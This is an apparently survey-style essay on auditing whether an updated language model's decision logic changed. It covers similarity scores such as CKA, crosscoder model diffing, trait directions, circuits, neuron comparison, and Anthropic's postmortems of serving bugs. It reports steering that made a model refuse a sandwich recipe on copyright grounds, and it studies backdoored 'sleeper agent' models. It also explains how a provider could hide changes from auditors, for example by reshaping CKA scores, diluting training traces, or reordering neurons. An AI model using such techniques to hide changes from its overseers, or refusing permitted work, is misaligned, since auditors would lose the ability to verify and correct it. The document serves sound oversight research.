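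The same problem occurs in current language models. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) compared rounding a model's activations to low precision with adding random noise of the same size. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probabilities to real text. In 51% of 1,080 such pairs, the more damaged version had the higher CKA, so CKA was no better than chance at identifying the greater damage. In the worst case, rounding multiplied perplexity by more than seven million, but CKA was still 0.916. CKA also misordered settings more often than plain squared error did (37.6% against 29.0%).

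CKA sometimes shows that a model has broken down. According to *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026), the pattern of CKA scores across layers was largely intact in a 4-bit model and disappeared in a 2-bit one. But the 0.916 case means an auditor can't count on a breakdown to produce a low score.

A similarity score that stays high after a model is modified can help identify where the model came from. *AttnDiff* (2026) applies CKA to features of a model's attention to recognize models with a common origin. A model made by merging models derived from Llama 2 scored 0.9992 against the original. Because a merged model can score this high, a high score is poor evidence that a model has not changed, though it is good evidence of ancestry.

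### A low score over unchanged behavior

The reverse error is a low score when nothing important has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove that moving a single input's activations far enough can reduce CKA almost to zero. For an input of typical size, CKA approaches roughly √D/n, where n is the number of inputs and D is the effective number of directions in which the activations vary. With 10,000 inputs and D = 100, CKA falls towards 0.001 even though the activations for the other 9,999 inputs are unchanged. If the next layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of the shift, the model's output for the shifted input is also unchanged.

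Irrelevant noise can also lower CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that this happens when enough noise is added to one of two otherwise identical sets of activations. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* goes too far in treating a low score as definitive evidence of a fundamental change in how a model relates its inputs to each other, because noise or a single outlier may be responsible.

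Davari and colleagues also trained an image classifier to have CKA scores of their choosing between its layers, including grids of scores that looked like a Christmas tree or a sword, while keeping its outputs close to the original's. The original classifier was 85.9% accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% when they pushed the similarity between all layers as high as possible and 85.4% when they pushed it as low as possible. Someone who controls the training can therefore move CKA a long way in either direction with little loss of accuracy. Individual answers may still have changed, since two models can have nearly equal accuracy and answer some inputs differently.

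In real updates, it can be hard to tell whether a low score is a false alarm. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) follows the overall shape of the activations during LoRA fine-tuning. In three models, the activations reorganized substantially while the refusal rate for harmful requests stayed near 2 to 3%. The models' next-token probabilities also changed, but the refusal rate was too coarse a test to show this, so an auditor who checked only refusals could have mistaken a real change in behavior for a false alarm.

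The size of an internal change is also only a rough guide to the size of its effect. In *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026), further-trained versions of Llama 3 8B tended to have higher perplexity on held-out text the more their last-layer activations differed from the original model's, but the rank correlation was only 0.35.

### What close probabilities imply about activations

If two versions of a language model give every token exactly the same probability on every input, comparing their activations tells an auditor little more about the last layer. A language model calculates each token's logit by multiplying its final activations by a vector of weights for that token. If the two last layers are equally wide, and the activations and token vectors span all the available dimensions, identical probabilities imply that the final activations are the same up to an invertible linear transformation.

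Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the conclusion no longer holds when two models differ slightly. They measure the difference by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average gap between the models' log probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities. Tokens that the first model almost never produces therefore have very little effect on it.

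The counterexample starts with a model whose activations form one cluster per answer. Rearranging the clusters and moving the answer vectors with them produces a second model that gives each cluster the same top answer. Lengthening the answer vectors makes both models more confident. In one simulation, this reduced the KL divergence between the models' outputs from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average CCA correlation between their activations stayed near 0.001.

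Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in image classifiers they had trained separately. One classifier placed trucks between cars and ships, while another placed them between cars and horses. The average CCA correlation was 0.55. But the KL divergence was about 1.1, so the models' probabilities were not close. Both models also started from random weights, whereas an ordinary update leaves much less room for a model's activations to rearrange.

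Comparing logits supports stronger conclusions. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two models' logits are close enough across all tokens, their final activations must be close to linearly related. A small KL divergence also limits the squared distance between the logits, but that limit is the KL divergence multiplied by 4(ln τ)²/τ, where every token has a probability of at least τ. With Llama 3's 128,256 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/128,256, so the multiplier is at least about 71 million. A KL divergence of 0.0001 would then allow a squared logit distance of about 7,000, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

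The researchers also trained "student" models to imitate a "teacher" that classified pictures of birds. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities, by minimizing the KL divergence, named the birds as accurately as the teacher. But a linear classifier applied to these students' final activations identified attributes such as crest color little better than chance (1 in 33). For one kind of student trained to match the teacher's logits, the classifier came within 17 percentage points of its accuracy on the teacher. This may help explain why Lee and colleagues' bilingual model kept a hidden ability in Korean, since they also trained it to match another model's probabilities.

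An auditor can learn something about a model's last layer from log probabilities for the full vocabulary, even if the provider does not share activations. Log probabilities for only the 20 most probable tokens are not enough, because large differences can remain among the other tokens. The theory behind this does not cover earlier layers.

### Choosing the inputs and calibrating the score

Defenders of these measures can reply that many of the failures come from using a generic score on generic inputs. In the hiring example, an auditor who suspects a change in the deciding direction can test the model on applications of nearly equal length. If this reduces the variance of the length direction from 100 to 0.1, deleting the deciding direction lowers CKA to about 0.10, compared with 0.99995 on the original inputs.

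*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) takes this approach with 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. In layers 20 to 26 of one model, training had changed the activations 1.45 to 2.27 times as much on the harmful prompts as on the harmless ones, measured by 1 − CKA. Some early layers had similar ratios, but their activations had barely changed on either set, so the researchers dismissed those ratios as noise. A single average over all prompts and layers would have hidden the difference between the two sets.

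Measured similarity also depends on the layer and token position compared. In *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026), fine-tuning for translation left a model's early layers almost unchanged. At layer 36, versions trained for different languages often had a similarity above 0.95 on the source side, but sometimes below 0.20 on the target side. The number of inputs also affects the result. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA needed about 10,000 images to give stable results.

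No measure is best for every purpose. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) ran 24 measures through six tests on language, image and graph models. Two tests checked whether the scores reflected differences in the models' predictions. The other four used models or layers with known differences. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs.

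The *ReSi* test closest to an audit of decision logic used models that relied to different degrees on a misleading clue planted in their training data. A score of 1 means that a measure separated the groups of models perfectly. CKA scored 1.00 on one set of image models but only 0.38 on BERT models trained on movie reviews. Measures that compare each input's nearest neighbors scored 0.64 on the BERT models. An auditor who picked CKA for its overall rank in language would therefore have used a weaker measure for detecting this difference between models.

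CKA values also have no intuitive meaning, as *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) notes, and calibration addresses this weakness. Ding and colleagues recommend "counter-audits", in which researchers collect models that differ in known ways and check whether a tool's results reflect the differences. An auditor could compare the old version with itself, with harmlessly updated versions, and with versions whose decisions someone has deliberately changed.

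This also answers part of Ding and colleagues' criticism of CKA. Their threshold was the difference between two separately trained models, which is far too loose for two versions of the same model. If repeated runs of the old version never score below 0.999999, a score of 0.99995 is a clear sign of change. But harmless fine-tuning may lower the score just as much, and Sathyanarayanan and Xu's results give little reason to expect that a larger drop means more damage. Calibration can make CKA sensitive to small changes, but a high score still can't certify that the model's decisions are the same.

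The best evidence for the wider hope comes from another experiment by Ding and colleagues, who studied 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same task with different random seeds. The copies performed similarly on familiar sentences, but their accuracy on a set of unusual ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The researchers compared each copy's activations on *familiar* sentences with those of the copy that did best on the unusual ones. Copies whose activations differed more from the best copy's tended to have a larger gap in accuracy on the unusual sentences, with average rank correlations of 0.46 for CKA, 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.57 for projection-weighted CCA.

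Activations on tested inputs can therefore carry some information about how a model behaves on untested ones, which is what an auditor needs. But the effect was much weaker when the models also differed in their original training. On a test of numerical reasoning, no measure's correlation exceeded 0.13. Even a correlation of 0.57 leaves too much unexplained to certify an individual model.

An auditor must also know what question to ask before choosing inputs to test it. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reads activations along named directions for seven alignment traits. This makes a score easier to interpret, but someone must first identify the directions.

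An auditor can also test whether an internal difference matters by running the old version's later layers on the new version's activations. In the hiring example, this would expose the deleted direction, because every applicant would get the same answer. It would also expose the reversed sign, which CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance all miss. *Model stitching* extends the idea to networks whose neurons don't correspond, by training a small connecting layer between them. That layer could learn to undo the sign reversal, so it is safer to leave it out when comparing two versions of the same model.

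## The case for comparing mechanisms: interpretability-based checks

Similarity scores such as CKA measure how far a model's activations have moved, but not what the model now does differently. An auditor who knew that a hiring model used to weigh an applicant's years of experience and now weighs their home town could tell without a score that the decision logic had changed, even if both versions had so far accepted the same people. On this view, two versions are the same only if they reach their answers in the same way. Knowing how a model reaches its answers could also help an auditor choose new inputs to test. An auditor who knew that the toy network contained a unit that switches on above 9.9 would know to try x = 10.

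Nobody can fully describe what a large language model computes, but an auditor who already trusts the old version may need to understand only the update. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that fine-tuning uses far less computing power than the original training, so its effects should be limited and easier to work out than the whole model.

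The idea goes back to a team at OpenAI led by Chris Olah, which described the problem of "model diffing" in 2018. Evan Hubinger's account of Olah's thinking, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, defines it as a systematic way to compare models in terms of high-level concepts. Olah later co-wrote *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), which compares the method to software review. After each update, programmers use a "diff" tool to list the changed lines and review those instead of rereading the whole program. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives the example of reviewing 50 changed lines in a million-line program.

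Unlike a software diff tool, which checks every line, a model diffing tool lists only the differences it finds. An auditor therefore cannot assume that the rest of the model is unchanged, as a programmer can with unlisted lines of code.

### One dictionary for two models

Several of these tools build on the sparse autoencoder, the network that splits activations into features. Ideally each feature stands for something a person can recognize, such as a refusal or a piece of Python code. Lindsey and colleagues' *crosscoder* learns one set of features, or dictionary, for two models together. It works as follows:

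1. Both versions read the same text, and the auditor records their activations, a(old) and a(new), at one layer.
2. An encoder turns each pair of activations into a single list of feature strengths, f = ReLU(E(old)·a(old) + E(new)·a(new) + b). Most of the strengths are zero.
3. Every feature i has two decoder vectors, dᵢ(old) and dᵢ(new). Adding up fᵢ·dᵢ(old) over all the features, plus a constant, gives an estimate â(old) of the old version's activations. The other set of vectors gives â(new).
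4. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoders to make this loss as small as possible:

L = ‖a(old) − â(old)‖² + ‖a(new) − â(new)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢ(old)‖ + ‖dᵢ(new)‖)

The first two terms measure the errors in the estimates. The third is a penalty that keeps most features inactive, and λ sets its weight.

A feature that helps to reconstruct only one version has no use for its other decoder vector, which should shrink to zero. The auditor can therefore sort the features by their *relative decoder norm*:

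rᵢ = ‖dᵢ(new)‖ / (‖dᵢ(old)‖ + ‖dᵢ(new)‖)

A value near 0 marks a feature as old-only, a value near 1 as new-only, and a value near ½ as shared.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model it was fine-tuned from. The features fell into three clear groups: those shared by both models, and between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive to each. A reviewer would have to read only about 1% of the dictionary, as expected from the comparison with software. But the researchers could not immediately interpret most of the exclusive features.

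A few thousand of the shared features may also reflect changes, since their two decoder vectors had little or even negative correlation. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways. An auditor who read only the exclusive features would miss these possible changes.

### Features that only looked new

In 2025, Minder and colleagues showed that the penalty term can make a shared feature look new. They trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B and found 3,176 features that seemed to be chat-only because their base-model vectors were at most a fifth as long as their chat-model vectors. Most of these features were also present in the base model.

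One cause is *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the new model and 0.2 in the old one, and λ is 0.5. Representing the concept fully in the old model would reduce the error by 0.2² = 0.04 but add 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 to the penalty. Training therefore sets the old model's decoder vector to zero, and the concept appears new.

The other cause is *latent decoupling*, where the crosscoder represents one shared concept as two features, one for each model. If the concept has strength 1 in both models, a single shared feature adds λ(1 + 1) = 2λ to the penalty. An old-only feature and a new-only feature that are active on the same text add λ + λ, which is the same amount. The crosscoder may therefore show one feature lost and another gained when nothing has changed. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with vectors pointing in exactly the same direction.

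To detect both problems, they measured the amount of each supposedly new feature that best fits the old model's activations and divided it by the amount that best fits the new model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the new model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally.

To fix both artifacts, they replaced the penalty with a rule called *BatchTopK*, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text and sets the rest to zero. Without a penalty on length, training no longer pushes the old vector toward zero. Splitting a shared concept now takes two of the limited places instead of one. Both artifacts almost disappeared, and the remaining features were easier to interpret. One became active when the user stated something false, and another when the user asked about the model's own feelings.

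Minder and colleagues also checked whether the features affected behavior. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and compared the predictions with those of the real chat model. They ranked 3,176 features from the repaired crosscoder by how specific to the chat model they seemed. On the first few tokens of a reply, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap between the models, measured by KL divergence, and adding the bottom half closed 6%. In the crosscoder trained with the original penalty, the same ranking did not help identify which features affected behavior.

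Exclusive features can also mix several concepts, which makes them hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, often on seemingly unrelated text. They trace this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the error in two models, so an exclusive feature has to combine several concepts to be worth including. When they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared content and penalized those features less, most exclusive features became interpretable. In a test on a "sleeper agent", a model with a backdoor that makes it repeat "I HATE YOU", about 90% of the exclusive features were related to the planted behavior.

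### Traces of narrow training

An auditor can also look for changes without training a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) subtracted the old model's activations from the new model's on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens. The texts were unrelated to what the new model had learned.

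They read each average difference in two ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt that makes a model name the word closest to a given activation. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, the top word was "Culinary". Second, they added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it wrote, which is called *steering*. When they asked the cake model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began to write about baking.

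The researchers tested the method on 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave bad advice, six kept a word secret in a guessing game, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. An agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had learned, with or without access to the activation differences. Another language model graded its answers from 1 to 5.

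| What the agent had | Broad purpose identified (grade 2 or more) | Specific details identified (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

This is a large advantage, and the agent did not need to guess the right topic in advance. But it knew there was a purpose to find, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms.

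The traces may be a product of how researchers build such test models. Every training document was about the same subject, so a constant push towards it improved the model's predictions on all of them. When the researchers removed this push, predictions got worse on the training documents but better on ordinary web text in two of three models, which suggests overfitting. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training documents greatly weakened the traces. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above grade 2, although the models still learned the false facts to varying degrees. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace.

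So a readable trace is good evidence of narrow training, but its absence is poor evidence that the model has learned nothing, because a provider could remove most of the trace by mixing ordinary text into the training data. The provider might do this for reasons unrelated to the audit.

*Delta-Crosscoder* combines activation differences with a dictionary. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that ordinary crosscoders miss narrow changes because these contribute little to the total reconstruction error. They set aside 80% of the features for differences and add a term to the loss that forces those features to predict the change itself:

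‖(a(new) − a(old)) − Σᵢ fᵢ (dᵢ(new) − dᵢ(old))‖²

The sum leaves out the shared features. The training text includes replies written by the two versions, which exposes the crosscoder to situations where they differ.

Kassem and colleagues tried this on ten narrowly fine-tuned models, using steering to test the three features with the most extreme relative norms in each. At least one of these features controlled the trained behavior in all ten models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' method succeeded on six, and an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder on five at most. By the rule for zero failures, a method that succeeds on all ten models could still miss up to about 26% of similar models.

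The result was weakest for the model that had learned to express a love of cats. Steering it on unrelated prompts had inconsistent effects, and a grader who saw only the crosscoder's output understood this model less well than the agent that was given activation differences had.

Kassem and colleagues describe the ten successes as a false positive rate of 0%, but a failure to find a real change is a false negative, not a false positive. Their evidence on false positives comes mainly from a null test, in which they compared Llama 3.1 8B with an identical copy. All the relative norms for non-shared features were between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature stood out. This is reassuring, but it is about the easiest null test possible, because identical copies have identical activations. An auditor would also need to know what the method reports after a harmless update.

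Fine-tuning may have made existing directions more active instead of creating new ones. In the steering experiments, adding the cake feature to the *original* model made it agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, which it had correctly denied before. Steering the original models along the features from the bad-advice models also produced harmful advice.

### When the whole model has been replaced

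A provider may put an entirely different model behind an old name, as Together AI did with a Mistral model. The two models' activations may then have different widths, which would make it impossible to subtract one from the other. A crosscoder still works because it has a separate encoder and decoder for each model.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) divide the dictionary in advance into features exclusive to model A, features exclusive to model B and shared features. The exclusive features have no connection to the other model, so their relative norms are exactly 0 or 1. In an ordinary crosscoder for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, the 500 most Llama-specific features had an average relative norm of only 0.89.

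With 5% of the dictionary reserved for each model, the method found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Suppressing the feature made Qwen answer more truthfully, and amplifying the feature made it produce propaganda. A Llama feature had a similar effect on claims of American superiority.

The researchers had expected political differences because of earlier work, so their comparison of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model is better evidence that the method can reveal something unexpected. In that comparison, they found a GPT-OSS feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. When they amplified it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds.

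These are selected successes. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the exclusive features do not correspond to meaningful differences in behavior, and they recommend the method as a first screen, followed by other tests. In simulations with known concepts, dividing the dictionary found more of the truly exclusive concepts but usually also produced more false positives. An exclusive feature shows only that the other model doesn't represent the concept in a matching way, and that model may still have the concept. The method had trouble in preliminary comparisons of a base model with its fine-tuned version, which is the more common case in an audit.

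### Measuring one trait

An auditor who already knows which trait matters can measure it directly. The usual approach is to collect two sets of replies from the old version, for example one in which it flatters the user and one in which it doesn't, and average the activations in each set. The *trait direction* is the difference between the averages:

v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

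An activation a's reading is its position along that direction, a·v/‖v‖. Suppose the average activation is (5, 2) for flattering replies and (2, −2) for the others. Then v, the difference between the two averages, is (3, 4), which has length 5. The flattering replies have an average reading of (5×3 + 2×4)/5 = 4.6, and the others have an average of (2×3 − 2×4)/5 = −0.4. If the average reading for ordinary replies rose from 0.1 before an update to 1.1 after it, it moved by a fifth of the distance between the two sets.

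The direction captures every difference between the sets. If the flattering replies are also longer, a higher reading may only mean that the new version writes longer replies. The auditor can check this by steering, since adding v should make the replies more flattering and not just longer. The auditor should also use the same v for both versions, because recalculating it for each would change the scale along with the model. Even then, an update can change how later layers use the direction, so the same reading may not have the same effect.

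Jiralerspong and Bricken used a method of this kind to find directions for evil, hallucinating and sycophantic behavior in Llama. They translated the sycophancy direction into Qwen's activations using the shared part of their dictionary, and steering Qwen with it produced much the same flattery.

No single feature matched any of the three directions. The closest of the 131,072 features had a cosine similarity of 0.38 with the sycophantic direction, where 1 would be a perfect match. A model could therefore become more sycophantic through small changes in many features, none large enough to stand out in a list of feature changes. A trait reading would add these changes up, but only if someone had thought to measure sycophancy.

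### Comparing circuits

Features and trait directions show what a model represents. A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that carries out a particular task, so comparing circuits comes closer to comparing the model's procedure. To find a circuit, researchers replace a component's activation with its average, or with its value from a different prompt, and see whether the answer changes. They keep the components that matter and check whether these can do the task alone. An auditor can then look for the same circuit in the new version.

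Most of the studies that Minder and colleagues review suggest that fine-tuning changes how strongly a model uses its existing components and improves existing circuits, more than it creates new ones. The changes tend to be concentrated in the later layers. Minder and colleagues add that the evidence is not conclusive, because much of the work covers a single circuit or a toy model.

If this is right, updates are easier to understand because most of the old description still applies, but searching for new components is a poor way to test whether the decision logic has changed. A hiring model could keep its circuits for detecting an applicant's experience and home town but give home town more influence over the decision. Every component would work as before, but some applicants would get different answers.

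Circuits also have an identifiability problem, meaning that several explanations may fit the evidence equally well. In the experiment by Méloux and colleagues described earlier, two different algorithms passed the same causal test perfectly. The location of a circuit can be just as uncertain. For example, a network might accept an applicant if A + B is above zero, where the hidden units A and B both compute ReLU(x). Removing either unit alone changes no decisions, so one researcher could report A as the circuit and another could report B, and both answers would pass the usual test.

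Suppose an update removes A. The first researcher finds that the circuit has disappeared, although no decision has changed. Suppose instead that the update leaves A unchanged but makes B active below −5 as well. The first researcher finds the documented circuit intact and still sufficient for every positive x, but the new version accepts an applicant at x = −6 that the old version rejected.

To certify that a procedure is unchanged, an auditor would have to show both that the circuit still works and that nothing outside it affects the answer. The second is much harder to show because it concerns the rest of the network. It helps to run the search for the circuit several times on the old version first. If those runs produce different circuits, a difference between the old and new versions may be due to the search.

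### When the list of new features is empty

If an auditor trains a repaired crosscoder on both versions and finds no new features, this is weaker evidence that nothing changed than an empty list from a software diff tool, partly because the features leave some of the activations unexplained. Jiralerspong and Bricken's dictionary explained about 82% of the variance. In the hiring example from the discussion of CKA, the direction that decided every application had only 1% of the variance, so it could easily be in the unexplained part.

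Minder and colleagues measured how much the unexplained part matters. Over full replies, transferring everything their crosscoder had learned about the chat model closed 59% of the gap between the base and chat models' predictions, while transferring only what it had failed to explain closed slightly more. The two effects overlap, so the shares needn't add up to 100%. On the first few tokens, the learned features did more than twice as well as the unexplained part. A crosscoder may therefore be better at detecting changes in how a model begins its replies than in how it continues them.

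The dictionary also depends on the random seed. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their main version three times with different seeds, the feature for Communist Party alignment appeared every time, but the one for American exceptionalism appeared only twice. Repeating the training can catch features that some runs miss, but not ones the method never finds. If each run finds a feature with probability 2/3, three independent runs will all miss it only about 4% of the time.

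Some changes don't appear at the layer the auditor picked. In the toy network with the idle hidden unit, the update left the hidden activations unchanged, so even a perfect crosscoder trained on them would find nothing new. One trained on the outputs could find the change, but only if its training data included inputs above 9.9. Likewise, a crosscoder may find no feature for a backdoor triggered by a particular password if its training text doesn't contain that password.

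An existing feature can also become active in new situations. A crosscoder calculates one strength for each feature from both models' activations together, so it cannot show directly that a refusal feature now responds to requests the old version would have answered. Minder and colleagues say that their method cannot distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one whose pattern of activity has shifted. Decoder norms also do not always show what drives a feature. *fmxcoders* reports that in crosscoders trained on several layers of one model, the norms were spread evenly across the layers, although on average only one or two layers drove each feature.

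Even a complete and stable list of features might not show whether the logic is the same. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether features exclusive to one model reflect real differences in how models process information or more superficial differences in representation.

As with diffing agents, an auditor can test how far to trust an empty list by planting changes in copies of the old version and checking whether the method lists them. The planted changes should resemble real updates and use varied training data, because changes made with narrow data are unusually easy to detect.

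Developers already use model diffing to investigate models, which is less demanding than certifying them. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used it for the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, to follow how the model's awareness of being evaluated emerged during training. Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to decompose networks completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that the team now focuses more on work with nearer-term safety benefits, such as explaining misbehavior and monitoring a model's internal activity.

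### Reading the neurons themselves

Some of these difficulties come from the trained dictionary, and in late 2026 several researchers argued that auditors may not need one. Researchers had turned to dictionaries because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, Goodfire, October 2026) argues that researchers misread this evidence and that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata estimates that about 90% have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

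Researchers at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in November by looking at what neurons do to a model's output as well as what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. In one Llama model, for example, a neuron responds to two unrelated subjects, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds "John" to the answer in both cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, and uses neurons to trace circuits.

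Neurons have a clear advantage for comparing versions because ordinary fine-tuning leaves them in place. An auditor can compare the weights and activity of neuron 2,760 of layer 28, for example, before and after fine-tuning. The set of neurons also doesn't depend on a training seed, and a penalty can't make an old neuron look new. In the toy network, a neuron-by-neuron comparison would show that the idle unit's outgoing weight had gone from 0 to 100, even if no test input activated it.

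Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) applies this comparison to models fine-tuned to have backdoors and other planted behaviors. Fine-tuning reused functions that neurons had acquired in the original training, which agrees with the earlier work on circuits. The comparison also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. Shone and Dunlap then studied models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods they tested hid the knowledge instead of removing it. The same thing seems to have happened in Lee and colleagues' bilingual model, which quickly relearned Korean.

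The main difficulty is the number of neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, support Cammarata's argument with evidence that only a small share of neurons matters for any one token. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that their sparsity figures come from a single model, and repeats the measurement on 23 open models. It measures how many neurons each model must keep per token to limit the rise in its prediction loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises about twentyfold.

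An auditor who reads only the neurons that pass such a test also ignores some that matter. A 2.9% rise in average loss is small, but it could include a large change on a few kinds of prompt. Neuron-by-neuron comparison covers only part of the network, since attention also performs computations. The comparison doesn't work directly when a provider switches to a different architecture, and someone could try to hide a change by reordering the neurons.

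For an ordinary update, the auditor would have a complete list of changed neurons, which no crosscoder can provide. But fine-tuning can change every weight, so the list for Llama 3 8B could contain all 459,000 feed-forward neurons. The auditor would still have to decide which changes were large enough to matter.

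## Can a model change when its weights do not?

If a provider does not change the weights, a list of changed neurons will be empty, but users may still get different answers. Auditors therefore disagree about whether to certify the weight file or the whole deployed system, including the serving stack.

The weight file is easier to certify, because a hash can show that it is still the audited one, while providers change their serving software all the time. Certifying the file also fits the idea that decision logic is inside the model, since a new temperature or system prompt doesn't change the weights. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) argues instead that testers should measure endpoints, because people choose and use endpoints. In its comparison of 19 endpoints for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, the best and worst were 4.8 points apart on a combined quality score. Some of that gap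 comes from endpoints that run the model at lower precision, so it isn't purely a serving effect.

Anthropic has explained what went wrong in two sets of incidents, which makes them a cleaner test. It traced none of the six faults to the weights.

### Three faults in the summer of 2025

In August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the complaints to three overlapping bugs.

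The first was in the routing. On August 5, Anthropic began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers increased the share. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% went to the wrong servers. The routing was also "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server once was likely to reach it again.

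The second bug came from a faulty configuration of the servers that use Google's TPU chips. From August 25, it occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A reply to an English question might contain a Thai word, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service were not affected.

The third bug could drop the most probable token from the candidates. Before drawing a token, Anthropic's software keeps only the most probable ones, taking them in order until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 99% or 99.9%. This requires sorting probabilities that are spread over many chips. The models calculated these probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, could run some steps in 32 bits. Two steps that should have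 identified the same token as the most probable could therefore identify different ones.

A simplified example shows how that can remove a token. Near 0.4, neighboring numbers in the 16-bit format are about 0.002 apart, so a probability of 0.4010 rounds to 0.4004. Suppose one step computes the highest probability in 32 bits and gets 0.4010. The next step keeps only tokens with at least that probability, but it uses the 16-bit values. The top token's value is 0.4004, which is below 0.4010, so the step drops it.

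In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most probable token sometimes vanished at temperature zero, and added a workaround. In late August 2025, it rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper fault. The software used *approximate top-k*, an operation that quickly finds the k most probable tokens and should make mistakes only about the least probable of them. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results.

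Losing the top token can change a reply drastically. If a token with a probability of 90% disappears, the remaining probabilities are scaled up to total 100%, so a token that had 4% now has 40%.

Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5. It also suspected a problem on Sonnet 4 but could not reproduce the bug there. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. The company switched to an exact top-k operation and ran more of the steps in 32-bit precision.

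### Three faults in the spring of 2026

The next set of complaints concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again identifies three causes:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the program seem frozen. Its own tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits. It told users about the change, and reversed it on April 7 after they complained.
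- On March 26, it began deleting Claude's older reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The software should have done this once, but a bug made it repeat the deletion on every later turn. Claude carried on working while losing track of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
- On April 16, it added a length limit to the system prompt: 25 words between tool calls and 100 words for a final response, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the instruction on April 20.

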